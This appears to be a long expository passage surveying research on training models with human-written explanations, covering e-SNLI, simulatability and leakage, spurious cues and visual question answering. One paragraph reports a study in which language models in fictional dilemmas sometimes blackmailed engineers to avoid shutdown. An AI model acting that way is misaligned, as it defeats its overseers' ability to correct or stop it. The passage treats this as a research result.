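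Here the mismatch in the last row would alert a reader, but an explanation head that also receives the predicted label, as in Camburu and colleagues' model, could hide the mismatch. During training, the label always agrees with the words of the review, so the head may learn to write whichever explanation fits the label.

The two heads need not separate in this way. A label head with the logit 5h₁ + 5h₂ fits the training reviews equally well, and weight decay favours it because it splits the weight evenly. If we then change h₂ from −1 to 1, the probability of "positive" rises from almost 0 to 0.5, so the explanation loss has influenced the decision by making h₂ available. If the encoding were a single number, both heads would have to use it, and a change that affected one could affect the other. The encoding f in the e-SNLI model has 16,384 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for the heads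 to use different ones.

The joint model's results suggest that labelling and explaining are at least partly separate. It labelled 80 of the first 100 SNLI test pairs correctly, but only 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. On MultiNLI, the same hand-grading found that just 1.92% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic. Label accuracy fell proportionally far less, from 84% to 57%. Writing a correct sentence is harder than picking one of three labels, so some of this gap would appear even if both outputs used the same information. Still, the model could label many pairs correctly without being able to state a valid reason. Camburu and colleagues also trained models that explain first and then choose the label from the explanation, which produced better explanations but somewhat lower accuracy.

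### Later tests of explanations as targets

By 2021, several groups had used written explanations as extra training targets and found no gain in accuracy. Hase and Bansal reviewed this work, including a 2020 study in which Narang and colleagues trained T5, a text-generating network, to produce labels and explanations together. Hase and Bansal called it surprising and possibly concerning that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its task performance.

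In their framework, an explanation can serve as an input as well as a target or a prior. To allow for inputs that the model has to find or generate, Hase and Bansal add a variable Z to Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto \int p(Y \mid Z, X, \theta)\,p(Z \mid X)\,p(\theta)\,dZ$$

Z could be an explanation retrieved from the training set. The same information can serve as an input or a prior. For example, in the regression y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₁x₂, where x₂ is either 0 or 1, we can treat x₂ as an ordinary input or as an instruction that sets the slope on x₁ to β₁ when x₂ = 0 and to β₁ + β₂ when x₂ = 1. The predictions are the same either way.

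Hase and Bansal argued that explanations are most promising as inputs. On an artificial task they designed, a model that retrieved explanations of earlier examples exceeded 95% accuracy, while models without explanations stayed below 65%. Retrieval did not improve accuracy on e-SNLI or two other existing datasets. They suggested that a large language model may already contain, or be able to infer, the information in an explanation. This can't be the only reason that using explanations as training targets did not improve accuracy, because Camburu and colleagues' recurrent network was not a large language model and did not become more accurate either.

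Explanations can have a very large effect on accuracy when a classifier receives them as inputs at test time as well as in training. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) tried this with 840 pairs from e-SNLI and found that human explanations raised the average accuracy of four pretrained classifiers by about 29 percentage points. Much of this gain may be leakage, since people's explanations of these pairs tend to reveal the label, and a person who can write one has already classified the pair. The gain is therefore weak evidence of what a model learns from explanations that it sees only in training.

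Results with images were more mixed. In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) used three datasets to compare models that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in writing. e-SNLI-VE replaces each premise in e-SNLI, which is a photo caption, with the photograph it describes. VCR has questions about film stills that require common sense, each with four possible answers. VQA-X has simpler questions about photographs. Kayser and colleagues trained each model once on the task alone and once on the task and the explanations together.

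| Model | Dataset | Task only | Task and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | e-SNLI-VE | 69.7 | 69.2 |
| PJ-X | VCR | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| FME | e-SNLI-VE | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| FME | VCR | 35.7 | 48.9 |
| e-UG | VQA-X | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| e-UG | e-SNLI-VE | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| e-UG | VCR | 69.3 | 69.8 |

Joint training improved the score in six of the seven comparisons, but four of those gains were half a point or less. FME made the two larger gains, of 2.3 points on e-SNLI-VE and 13.2 points on VCR. The strongest model, e-UG, which combines a pretrained image-and-text network with the language model GPT-2, gained very little on any dataset. Kayser and colleagues suggest that explanations may act as "learning instructions" by forcing the model to form an encoding from which it can extract both the answer and the reason. They compared only these two kinds of training, so FME's gains could also have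 come from having a sentence as an extra target, regardless of its content.

Language can also shape how a model represents images without being part of its decision. Andreas and colleagues (2018) had models describe a task in words and then work from the description. Mu and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers did better when descriptions were used only to shape the internal representation, not as a step in the decision. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, applied this approach to agents that learn by trial and error.

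### Agents that learned to predict explanations

Lampinen and colleagues train agents that move around a simulated room with four objects and receive a reward for choosing the odd one out. The odd object might be the only green one in one episode and the only large one in another. The objects share their other properties in pairs, so the agent has to consider all four objects. During training, the environment supplies short explanations that name either the relevant properties of the object the agent is facing or the feature that made its choice right or wrong. The agent learns to predict these explanations as an extra output and does not need them during testing.

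Agents trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time in both a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional environment. Agents trained without them partly learned the two-dimensional task but stayed near chance in the three-dimensional one. All the agents in the two-dimensional environment also learned to reconstruct the images they saw. Reconstruction requires far more information than a short explanation, but it was not enough on its own for agents to learn the full task. Those trained without explanations relied on position and colour and mostly failed to learn shape and texture.

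Another experiment tested which feature agents relied on. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three. In testing, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whichever feature it was. The rewards were identical in all these conditions, so the explanations determined which feature the agents relied on.

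In the two-head example, the label did not depend on the feature cited in the explanation. These agents could in principle have ignored the cited feature too. They did not, possibly because they learned to predict the explanations much sooner than they learned to choose the right object. By the time the part of the network that selects actions began to improve, the feature named in the explanations was probably already easy to extract from its input.

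The content of the explanations also mattered. The benefit disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues replaced them with sentences drawn at random from those possible in any room. Sentences that were true of the current room but unrelated to what the agent was doing helped much less than the originals. In the hardest version, agents had to change objects' properties with a "magic wand" to find out which feature brought a reward, and they learned this only with explanations that responded to their behaviour. Giving the agents explanations as inputs did not help, perhaps because an input is easier to ignore than a target.

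This is much stronger evidence than the e-SNLI results, but it comes from a very different setting. A program generated the explanations, which were always accurate and consistently worded. The agents were also learning to act, and apart from the explanations, only the reward indicated which object was correct. The deconfounding experiment had only three training runs per condition.

### When explanations have helped

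Explanations have tended to improve performance when labels or rewards alone did not teach the model enough. The agents in three-dimensional environments stayed near chance when trained on reward alone, whereas the SNLI classifier reached 84% accuracy from labels alone. Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations helped more on more complex tasks. In *Show Me How It's Done* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2024), language models fine-tuned on explanations solved tasks that they could not solve without explanations. Detailed explanations helped small models more than large ones, while large models gained almost as much from short explanations as from long ones.

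Explanations don't always help much, even when a model has room to improve. On VCR, PJ-X started almost as low as FME but gained only 0.5 points. The explanations also need to identify something relevant to the answer that the model can find in the input. Lampinen and colleagues' program named the decisive feature in the same words every time. In e-SNLI, thousands of people chose their own words, and a contradiction explanation had to mention only one of the possible reasons. This variation probably makes it harder to learn a general rule from the e-SNLI explanations, though none of these studies varied the explanations' consistency separately from task difficulty.

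### Meaningless explanations for a language model

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, ran a form of the random-explanation control on Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it to rate how natural, comprehensive and on-topic the responses in conversations were. For each of six datasets, they used 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. The ratings and explanations came from larger and similar-sized language models. Three models each answered four versions of the prompt. The researchers then averaged the twelve ratings and used one model to merge the twelve explanations.

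Training on explanations as well as ratings gave a lower test loss on the ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. Models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while the test loss of models trained on both stayed stable. On a mixture of the six datasets, explanations reduced the mean squared error for naturalness by 28% to 34%, depending on the test set. On a test set of 500 conversations on which two human experts had agreed exactly, the error fell from 0.0175 to 0.0117.

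Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words, drawn from sources that had more or less to do with the original text.

| Extra training target | What it can tell the model | Naturalness error compared with ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | The reasons given for this rating | Lowest |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | Which words go with the rating | Lower |
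| Random words from all explanations | The vocabulary of the task | Lower |
| Random dictionary words | Nothing about the task | Little benefit; similar or slightly worse on several test sets |

Random words drawn from all the explanations reduced the model's error even though they carry no information about the conversation being classified, so some of the gain must come from something other than the reasons in the explanations. Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as noise that prevents overfitting. The results with dictionary words show that not all extra text helps. The original explanations consistently did best, so their content probably contributed, but unlike random words they are also fluent. None of the substitutes was an intact explanation of a different conversation, which would have separated the effect of relevance from that of fluency.

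Two other results suggest that the specific reasons mattered less than one might expect. Explanations of how confident the rating was worked about as well as ordinary explanations of why it was right, and using both kinds together added little. This may be because the two kinds share much of their vocabulary. Cutting the explanations to their first 25 to 50 words also preserved most of the benefit. Those words usually summarised the verdict, so part of the benefit may have come from repeating the rating in words.

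Training on explanations also changed the model's internal computations. Shah and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it concentrates it on a few. Models trained on explanations had higher entropy in layers 26 to 31 than models trained only on ratings, and usually slightly lower entropy in the last of the 32 layers. The researchers interpret this as more thorough deliberation before a decision. The measurements are equally compatible with a model that forms its rating and its explanation in different ways, because nobody altered the information behind the explanation to see whether the rating changed.

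Training on reasons can also affect behaviour well beyond the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas like those in which language models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one such test. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. These tests measure the model's behaviour, not whether its decisions follow the reasons it gives.

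## Whether the label follows the written explanation

A network that produces a label and an explanation from the same encoding can compute the two separately, as the example with two heads showed. An explain-then-predict model prevents this by using two networks. The first reads the input and writes an explanation, and the second chooses the label from that explanation alone, so the input can affect the label only through the explanation.

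### Labels from the explanation alone

Camburu and colleagues built two explain-then-predict models for e-SNLI. Both were less accurate than their joint model but gave better explanations. Label accuracy was 83.96% for the joint model, 81.59% for the simpler explain-then-predict model, and 81.71% for the one whose explaining network had access to individual words of the premise and hypothesis. When graded by hand, 34.68%, 49.8% and 64.27% of their explanations were correct, respectively. Part of that gain comes from tuning the joint model for label accuracy and the others for predicting the explanation's words.

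e-SNLI (Camburu et al., 2018) argues that when a model writes an explanation before choosing a label and gets the label right, we can have more confidence that it did so for the right reasons. Another result in the paper weakens this argument. A network that read only the human explanations, without the sentence pairs, recovered the label 96.83% of the time, partly because annotators phrase explanations differently for different labels. They tend to write that one thing "implies" another for entailment, "does not imply" it for neutral pairs, and "cannot" be true for contradictions.

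Suppose the explaining network has learned that "sleeping" in a hypothesis usually means a contradiction. It generates "A man cannot sleep while riding a bike", and the labelling network has learned to output "contradiction" whenever the explanation contains "cannot". Changing "cannot" to "can" would change the label, so the label depends on the explanation. But the explaining network produced "cannot" because of the spurious cue "sleeping", and the fact that a man cannot sleep while cycling had no effect on the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly argue that a network that explains first must already have predicted a label implicitly.

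Explanations without such wording cause the opposite problem. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A network given only this explanation cannot determine which of the two labels is correct.

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much information is lost this way. They used T5 models on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions with written explanations. For CoS-E, the labelling network also received the answer choices.

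| What the labelling network reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and human explanation | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Human explanation only | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Explanation from a joint model | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Explanation from an explain-first model | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

Hiding the input lowers the score by only one point on e-SNLI, where annotators were asked to write self-contained explanations, but by up to 12 points on CoS-E. The joint model's explanations indicate the correct label more often than those of the explain-first model, which was trained without labels.

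One compromise is to let the second network read the input as well as the explanation. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) did this for common-sense questions. The second network can then ignore the explanation, and sometimes it did. In many of the questions it got wrong, the generated explanation contained the right answer, such as "dresser drawer".

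### Simulatability and leakage

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its answers. The observer has to predict the answer the model gave, even if it was wrong, so an explanation of the correct answer doesn't help when the model chose a different one.

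An explanation can help simply by giving the answer away, which Hase and colleagues call label leakage. One question in their data asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the choices "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model's explanation reads "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", so an observer could pick the answer without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, because they estimate that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. They want to know whether the explanation also helps in other ways.

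For each example i, let x be the input, ê the explanation and ŷ the model's answer. The expression 1[ŷ | x, ê] is 1 if the observer predicts the answer correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. The explanation leaks, written k = 1, if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, averages the observer's improvement within each group and then gives the two groups equal weight:

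$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. For those, the observer predicts 800 answers correctly from the input alone and all 900 with the explanation, a gain of 11.1 percentage points. For the other 100, it predicts 70 correctly from the input alone and 60 with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 9 points, but LAS is the average of the two groups' changes, (11.1 − 10) / 2, or about 0.6.

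The observer was a T5 network, which let Hase and colleagues score whole datasets. They compared four models, also built on T5, that use explanations in different ways. Two are joint models, one of which writes the explanation from the input alone and the other from the input and the label it has chosen. The other two are serial models, in which a classifier reads the input and generated explanations. One writes a single explanation, as Rajani and colleagues' model does. The other writes an explanation supporting each possible answer, and the classifier scores each answer with its explanation. The table gives LAS with 95% confidence intervals.

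| Source of explanations | SNLI | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| Joint, from the input alone | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
| Joint, from the input and chosen label | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| Serial, one explanation | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| Serial, one explanation per answer | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

The joint model that explains from the input alone has the lowest score on SNLI and a clearly negative one on the common-sense questions. When its explanations did not leak the label, they tended to mislead the observer about the model's answer. Although a single network was trained to label and explain at once, its explanations often supported a different label from the one it gave.

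Writing the explanation after the label largely fixes this on SNLI, where the LAS score matches that of people. But in that model the label cannot depend on the explanation, because the label comes first. LAS measures how much the explanation reveals about the answer, not how much the explanation contributed to it. For example, a model might label reviews by their punctuation and then write "The reviewer hates the film" after every negative label. Its labels for those reviews would be easy to predict from the explanation, even though the explanation leaves out the punctuation. In the serial models, the classifier reads the explanations, so its label can depend on them, but it can also rely on the input.

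The automatic observer is an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 examples, their judgements of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, but the scores for individual examples correlated at only 0.29. Crowd workers gave higher quality ratings to explanations that leaked the label, and their ratings did not track LAS, so people can prefer an explanation that restates the answer to one that helps them understand it.

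Hase and colleagues also trained joint models to write explanations that helped the observer, with a penalty for leakage. On the common-sense questions, this cut leakage from 85.58% to 75.21% in the model that explains its chosen label. But with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant. None of the four basic designs differed significantly in accuracy from a T5 model trained on labels alone, which matches the earlier results on written explanations as targets.

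### Do labels and explanations respond to the same things?

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the two indirect tests described earlier, adding noise and removing important words, to joint models built on T5. On CoS-E 1.0, labels and explanations both stayed stable up to a noise variance of 15 and broke down at 20. For a question about why people eat hamburgers with friends, the model kept answering "have fun", with a sensible explanation, until the variance reached 20. It then gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results were similar on the other two datasets.

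This is weak evidence of a connection. Noise damages every word at once, so two unconnected processes that are about equally sensitive to it would fail at about the same noise level. In the example with two heads, noise strong enough to obscure the question mark would probably obscure "hate" as well.

The word-removal test is more selective. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients to rank words by importance, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% in the training and test data, retrained the model and compared the result with masking random words. Masking the words that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the words that mattered for the label. Masking the words that mattered for the label also worsened the explanations more than random masking did, on all three datasets.

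The model with two heads would fail this test. Masking "hate" and "love" would ruin its explanations but leave its labels intact, because the punctuation would still be there. T5's success is therefore evidence against a complete separation between labels and explanations, but a partial one remains possible. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe association between the two as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

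### Planted spurious features

If training on explanations makes a model decide for better reasons, it should rely less on spurious features. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* with training sets in which an irrelevant cue predicted the label perfectly. In one set, all 500 posts labelled "offensive" were longer than a threshold and all 500 inoffensive ones were shorter. Other cues were a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership of a cluster of similar texts, which people would struggle to notice. The cues did not predict the label in the test sets.

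They trained the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, either to give only the label or to write an explanation and then the label. Besides accuracy, they measured the correlation between the model's labels and the cue on the test set, where 0 means no association. Each cell below gives the result for the model trained on labels only, then for the model trained with explanations. The last two columns are averages over cues.

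| Task | Accuracy, no cue in training | Accuracy, cue in training | Correlation with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE: which sentence makes sense | 97.0 → 95.6 | 91.9 → 91.7 | 0.140 → 0.095 |
| CREAK: is the claim true | 84.2 → 85.0 | 69.1 → 79.1 | 0.540 → 0.232 |
| e-SNLI: does the premise entail the hypothesis | 91.6 → 89.2 | 71.4 → 84.4 | 0.494 → 0.179 |
| SBIC: is the post offensive | 79.0 → 75.0 | 67.9 → 70.4 | 0.363 → 0.161 |

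Explanations slightly lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks when there was no cue to avoid. When the training data contained a cue, explanations helped most where the model trained on labels relied heavily on it. On e-SNLI, with the text cluster as the cue, explanations began to help only when the correlation between cue and label in the training data exceeded about 0.8. Smaller models benefited less from explanations when there was a cue and lost more accuracy when there wasn't. For the smallest GPT-3 model, explanations lowered accuracy by 13.2 points without a cue and raised it by 1.8 points with one.

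The falling correlations are direct evidence that the model relies less on the cue, but they don't show what replaced it. The model also generates its explanation before its label, so the label can depend on that text. The benefit could come from how training changed the model or from having the explanation available at test time. Ludan and colleagues state that they use human explanations only as a training signal and don't claim that these explanations reveal how the model decides.

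In a random-explanation control on CREAK and e-SNLI, each training example was given an explanation written for another example with the same label. These mismatched explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.85 points over labels alone, compared with 10.25 points when each example had its own explanation. Roughly a quarter of the gain therefore did not require explanations that fitted the input.

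The correlations in this control should be compared without their signs, because a strong negative correlation also means that the label and the cue are linked. On CREAK, the three correlations with irrelevant explanations were 0.457, 0.319 and −0.427. Ignoring the signs, the averages with irrelevant explanations are about 0.40 on CREAK and 0.34 on e-SNLI, between the values for labels alone and those for real explanations. This ordering agrees with the accuracy results. With the signs included, positive and negative values partly cancel, and the averages fall to 0.116 on CREAK and 0.134 on e-SNLI. These are lower than the averages with real explanations (0.253 and 0.192), which makes irrelevant explanations look better at removing reliance on the cue.

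### Spurious features already in the data

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Alexis Ross is not the Ross cited for the gradient penalty.) They studied spurious features already in SNLI and in a set of common-sense questions, and trained over 700 models with 140 to 774 million parameters. The models wrote the label first, so an explanation could affect it only through what the models had learned in training.

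Explanations made some models more robust when there was little training data, but with more data they often made models rely more on spurious features. BART-Large, a text-generating network, was an exception on SNLI. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones of the same family, as Ludan and colleagues also found. T5 gave mixed results, and on the common-sense questions most of the gains on hard test examples were no larger than the random variation between training runs.

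Ross and colleagues also shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their inputs. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for BART-Large with 1,000 SNLI training pairs.

| Test | Labels only | Effect of real explanations | Effect of shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test pairs | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Pairs that people edited to change the label | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
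| Pairs designed to expose crude rules about sentence structure | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |
| Pairs that a classifier gets wrong from the hypothesis alone | 73.68 | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Pairs in which spurious features suggest the wrong label | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |

Accuracy on the pairs about sentence structure stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. On every other test, real explanations improved performance and shuffled ones reduced it. If the explanations had helped only by reducing overfitting, shuffled ones should have helped too. Three other models showed a similar pattern, so the content of the explanations mattered in this setting.

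The two random-explanation controls gave conflicting results on whether irrelevant explanations help. One likely reason is that Ludan and colleagues only exchanged explanations between examples with the same label. Their irrelevant explanations therefore kept wording associated with the label, which the model could read before answering. A shuffle that ignores labels would also pair many examples with explanations for the wrong label.

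Relevant content did not always help either. On the common-sense questions, Ross and colleagues found that, with 1,000 examples, explanations of why the right answer is right raised BART-Large's accuracy by 2.2 points, but explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1. The explanations of wrong answers are longer, but they still lowered accuracy when shortened.

A much larger out-of-distribution evaluation addressed a different question, so it does not settle the matter. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to write labels and explanations, using either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations generated by GPT-3. They tested about 700 trained models on 19 other datasets, covering inference, fact-checking and detecting false statements in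 summaries.

Models trained on a few examples performed almost as well on the new datasets as models trained on a full source dataset. The choice of source dataset mattered more than the method of selecting examples from it. OLMo improved almost steadily up to 128 examples per label, while T5 changed little, perhaps because its earlier training had included similar tasks. But all the models, including the baselines, learned from explanations, so the results can't show whether explanations made the labels more robust.

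Yang and colleagues also found that models with more accurate labels tended to write better explanations. The researchers scored explanations with a network trained to predict whether people would find them acceptable, so the scores measure plausibility. We would expect this link even if labels and explanations came from separate processes. When a model mislabels a pair and then explains its label, the explanation supports a false claim, and readers will usually reject it.

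### Training a model to describe its own decisions

Human explanations describe why a label is right, so training on them can make a model's explanations faithful only if its decisions come to match the human reasons. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, started from the model's decisions instead. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's own label fell, which is the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale. They then trained the model to explain its label by naming the word with the largest drop, rewriting the text with that word blanked out, or replacing the word so that the label would change. If "hate" had the largest drop in "I hate waking up early", the explanations would be "hate", the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and "I love waking up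 early".

Doi and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if editing the text accordingly changes the model's label. The table shows the percentage of faithful explanations for Tulu-2, a 13-billion-parameter language model, before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment of posts | SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Blank out the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
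| Replace the word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Faithfulness improved in seven of the nine cases. Training on correct labels alone helped little or not at all in most settings. The benefits partly carried over to other styles of explanation and, for word-naming explanations, to other tasks. The percentages remain low partly because the test is strict. Even the constructed word-naming explanations changed the label in only 30.4% of sampled sentiment examples, because one word is often not enough to reverse a decision.

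This shows that training can bring explanations closer to decisions, but here it did so by changing the explanations, without training the model to decide for better reasons. If Tulu-2 relied on a spurious word, the training would teach it to name that word. The model could also improve without any access to its own workings. Words such as "hate", "love" and "not" affect almost any sentiment classifier, so a model could score well by learning which words usually matter.

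Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, address that possibility with a version of simulatability. They count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In one example, a language model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer sees the answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer for a real patient who differs in at most two respects. An explanation that only restates the original answer doesn't help, because the observer has already seen that answer. This test could also catch the model that labels reviews by punctuation. If that model labels "I hate this movie?" negative and gives the explanation "The reviewer hates the film", an observer would wrongly expect it to label "I hate this movie!" negative too.

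Their score is the fraction of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of inputs about health, business and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as observers, including some of the 18. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, which corresponds to between 3.8 and 10.8 points of accuracy.

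They then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the leading models in each family, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The gain for GPT-5 models, for example, fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference was consistent even when the outside model was stronger, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that other models lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained, so most of what helped the observer was a sensible account of the case that another capable model could also provide.

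Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The study tested finished models and did not train them on gold explanations, so it shows how informative their explanations can be, but not whether explanation supervision makes them informative.

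## Questions about images: random regions gave the same gains, until the training objective changed

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What colour are the bananas?", and chooses an answer from a fixed list of more than a thousand. It can often choose correctly without using the photograph. Wu and Mooney point out in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) that, in one training set, about 40% of questions beginning with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". The opening words of a question are therefore a spurious feature. Researchers have tried to reduce reliance on these words by training models to use the parts of the image that people looked at.

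### A test set with reversed answer frequencies

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built a dataset that penalises this shortcut. They pooled questions from an existing dataset, VQAv2, and grouped those with the same opening words and the same answer. For example, "What colour is the dog?" and "What colour is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white", but in different groups if one answer is "black". They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. The resulting dataset, VQA-CPv2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Both sets use photographs from the same source, so they differ mainly in how often each answer is correct.

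A rule that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words scores 32.06% on VQAv2 but only 8.76% on VQA-CPv2. The model that won a 2016 competition drops from 59.71% to 36.33%.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) report in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the answer frequencies in the VQA-CPv2 training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other, so an answer that is common in training tends to be rare in testing. A model can therefore improve its score on VQA-CPv2 simply by giving the common training answers less often.

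### HINT and SCR

The two best-known methods for training on image regions, HINT and SCR, start from the same network, UpDn. A separate object detector finds up to 36 objects in the photograph and describes each with a list of 2,048 numbers. UpDn takes the question and these lists as input, uses attention to weight the objects, and scores every possible answer. A rationale for this network is a set of detected objects.

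For HINT, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used data from people who had seen a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. These attention maps cover about 6% of the questions. Each detected object k gets a human importance score

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}(k)}{E_{\text{in}}(k)+E_{\text{out}}(k)}$$

where E_in and E_out are the average human attention inside and outside the object's box. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The network's own importance score, α_k, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the object's numbers, added up over all of them. The loss compares how the two sets of scores rank the objects:

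$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HINT}} = \sum_{(r',r)\in S}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r| + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

Here S contains every pair of objects that the network ranks in the opposite order to people, and λ weights the ordinary task loss instead of the explanation loss. Suppose people ranked the bananas above the stand they lie on, but the network's scores are 0.1 for the bananas and 0.4 for the stand. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss, and it adds nothing once the network ranks the bananas higher.

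Selvaraju and colleagues also applied this ranking loss to the attention weights, and test accuracy was 39.37%, compared with 39.49% for UpDn without the loss. They argue that later layers can ignore what the attention selects. When they hid objects one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

HINT reached 46.73% on VQA-CPv2. The paper describes the resulting model as right for the right reasons, but its measurements give little support for this. The rank correlation between the model's gradients and the human maps on test images rose from 0.007 to 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with people therefore remained very low even for the gradients, which HINT trains directly.

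SCR addresses a different error. Asked "What is the man eating?" about a man with a banana, UpDn may answer "hot dog" because that answer is common in training, even though the banana strongly influences its score for "banana". Wu and Mooney therefore use two losses. The first takes a set I of up to six objects that are probably relevant and requires at least one of them to influence the correct answer a* as much as any object outside the set:

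$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i\in I}\sum_{j\notin I}\max\big(S(a^*,v_j)-S(a^*,v_i),\,0\big)$$

S(a, v_i) is again a summed gradient, this time of the probability of answer a with respect to object i. The object that gives the minimum is called v*. The second loss applies when the network prefers wrong answers to the correct one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a\in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a^*,v^*)\big)$$

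B contains up to five of those wrong answers, and w(a) is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, such as "cattle" for "cow". In the example, this loss makes the banana count less towards "hot dog" and more towards "banana".

Wu and Mooney selected the relevant objects in three ways. Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 was 49.17% when they used the human attention maps, 49.45% when they matched the nouns in written explanations to the names of detected objects, and 48.47% when they used only the nouns in the question and its answer. UpDn alone scored 39.7%, so almost nine points of the gain required no human explanations. But the third set of objects included more than half of those in the other two, so these results do not show whether the choice of objects mattered.

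### Human, irrelevant and random regions

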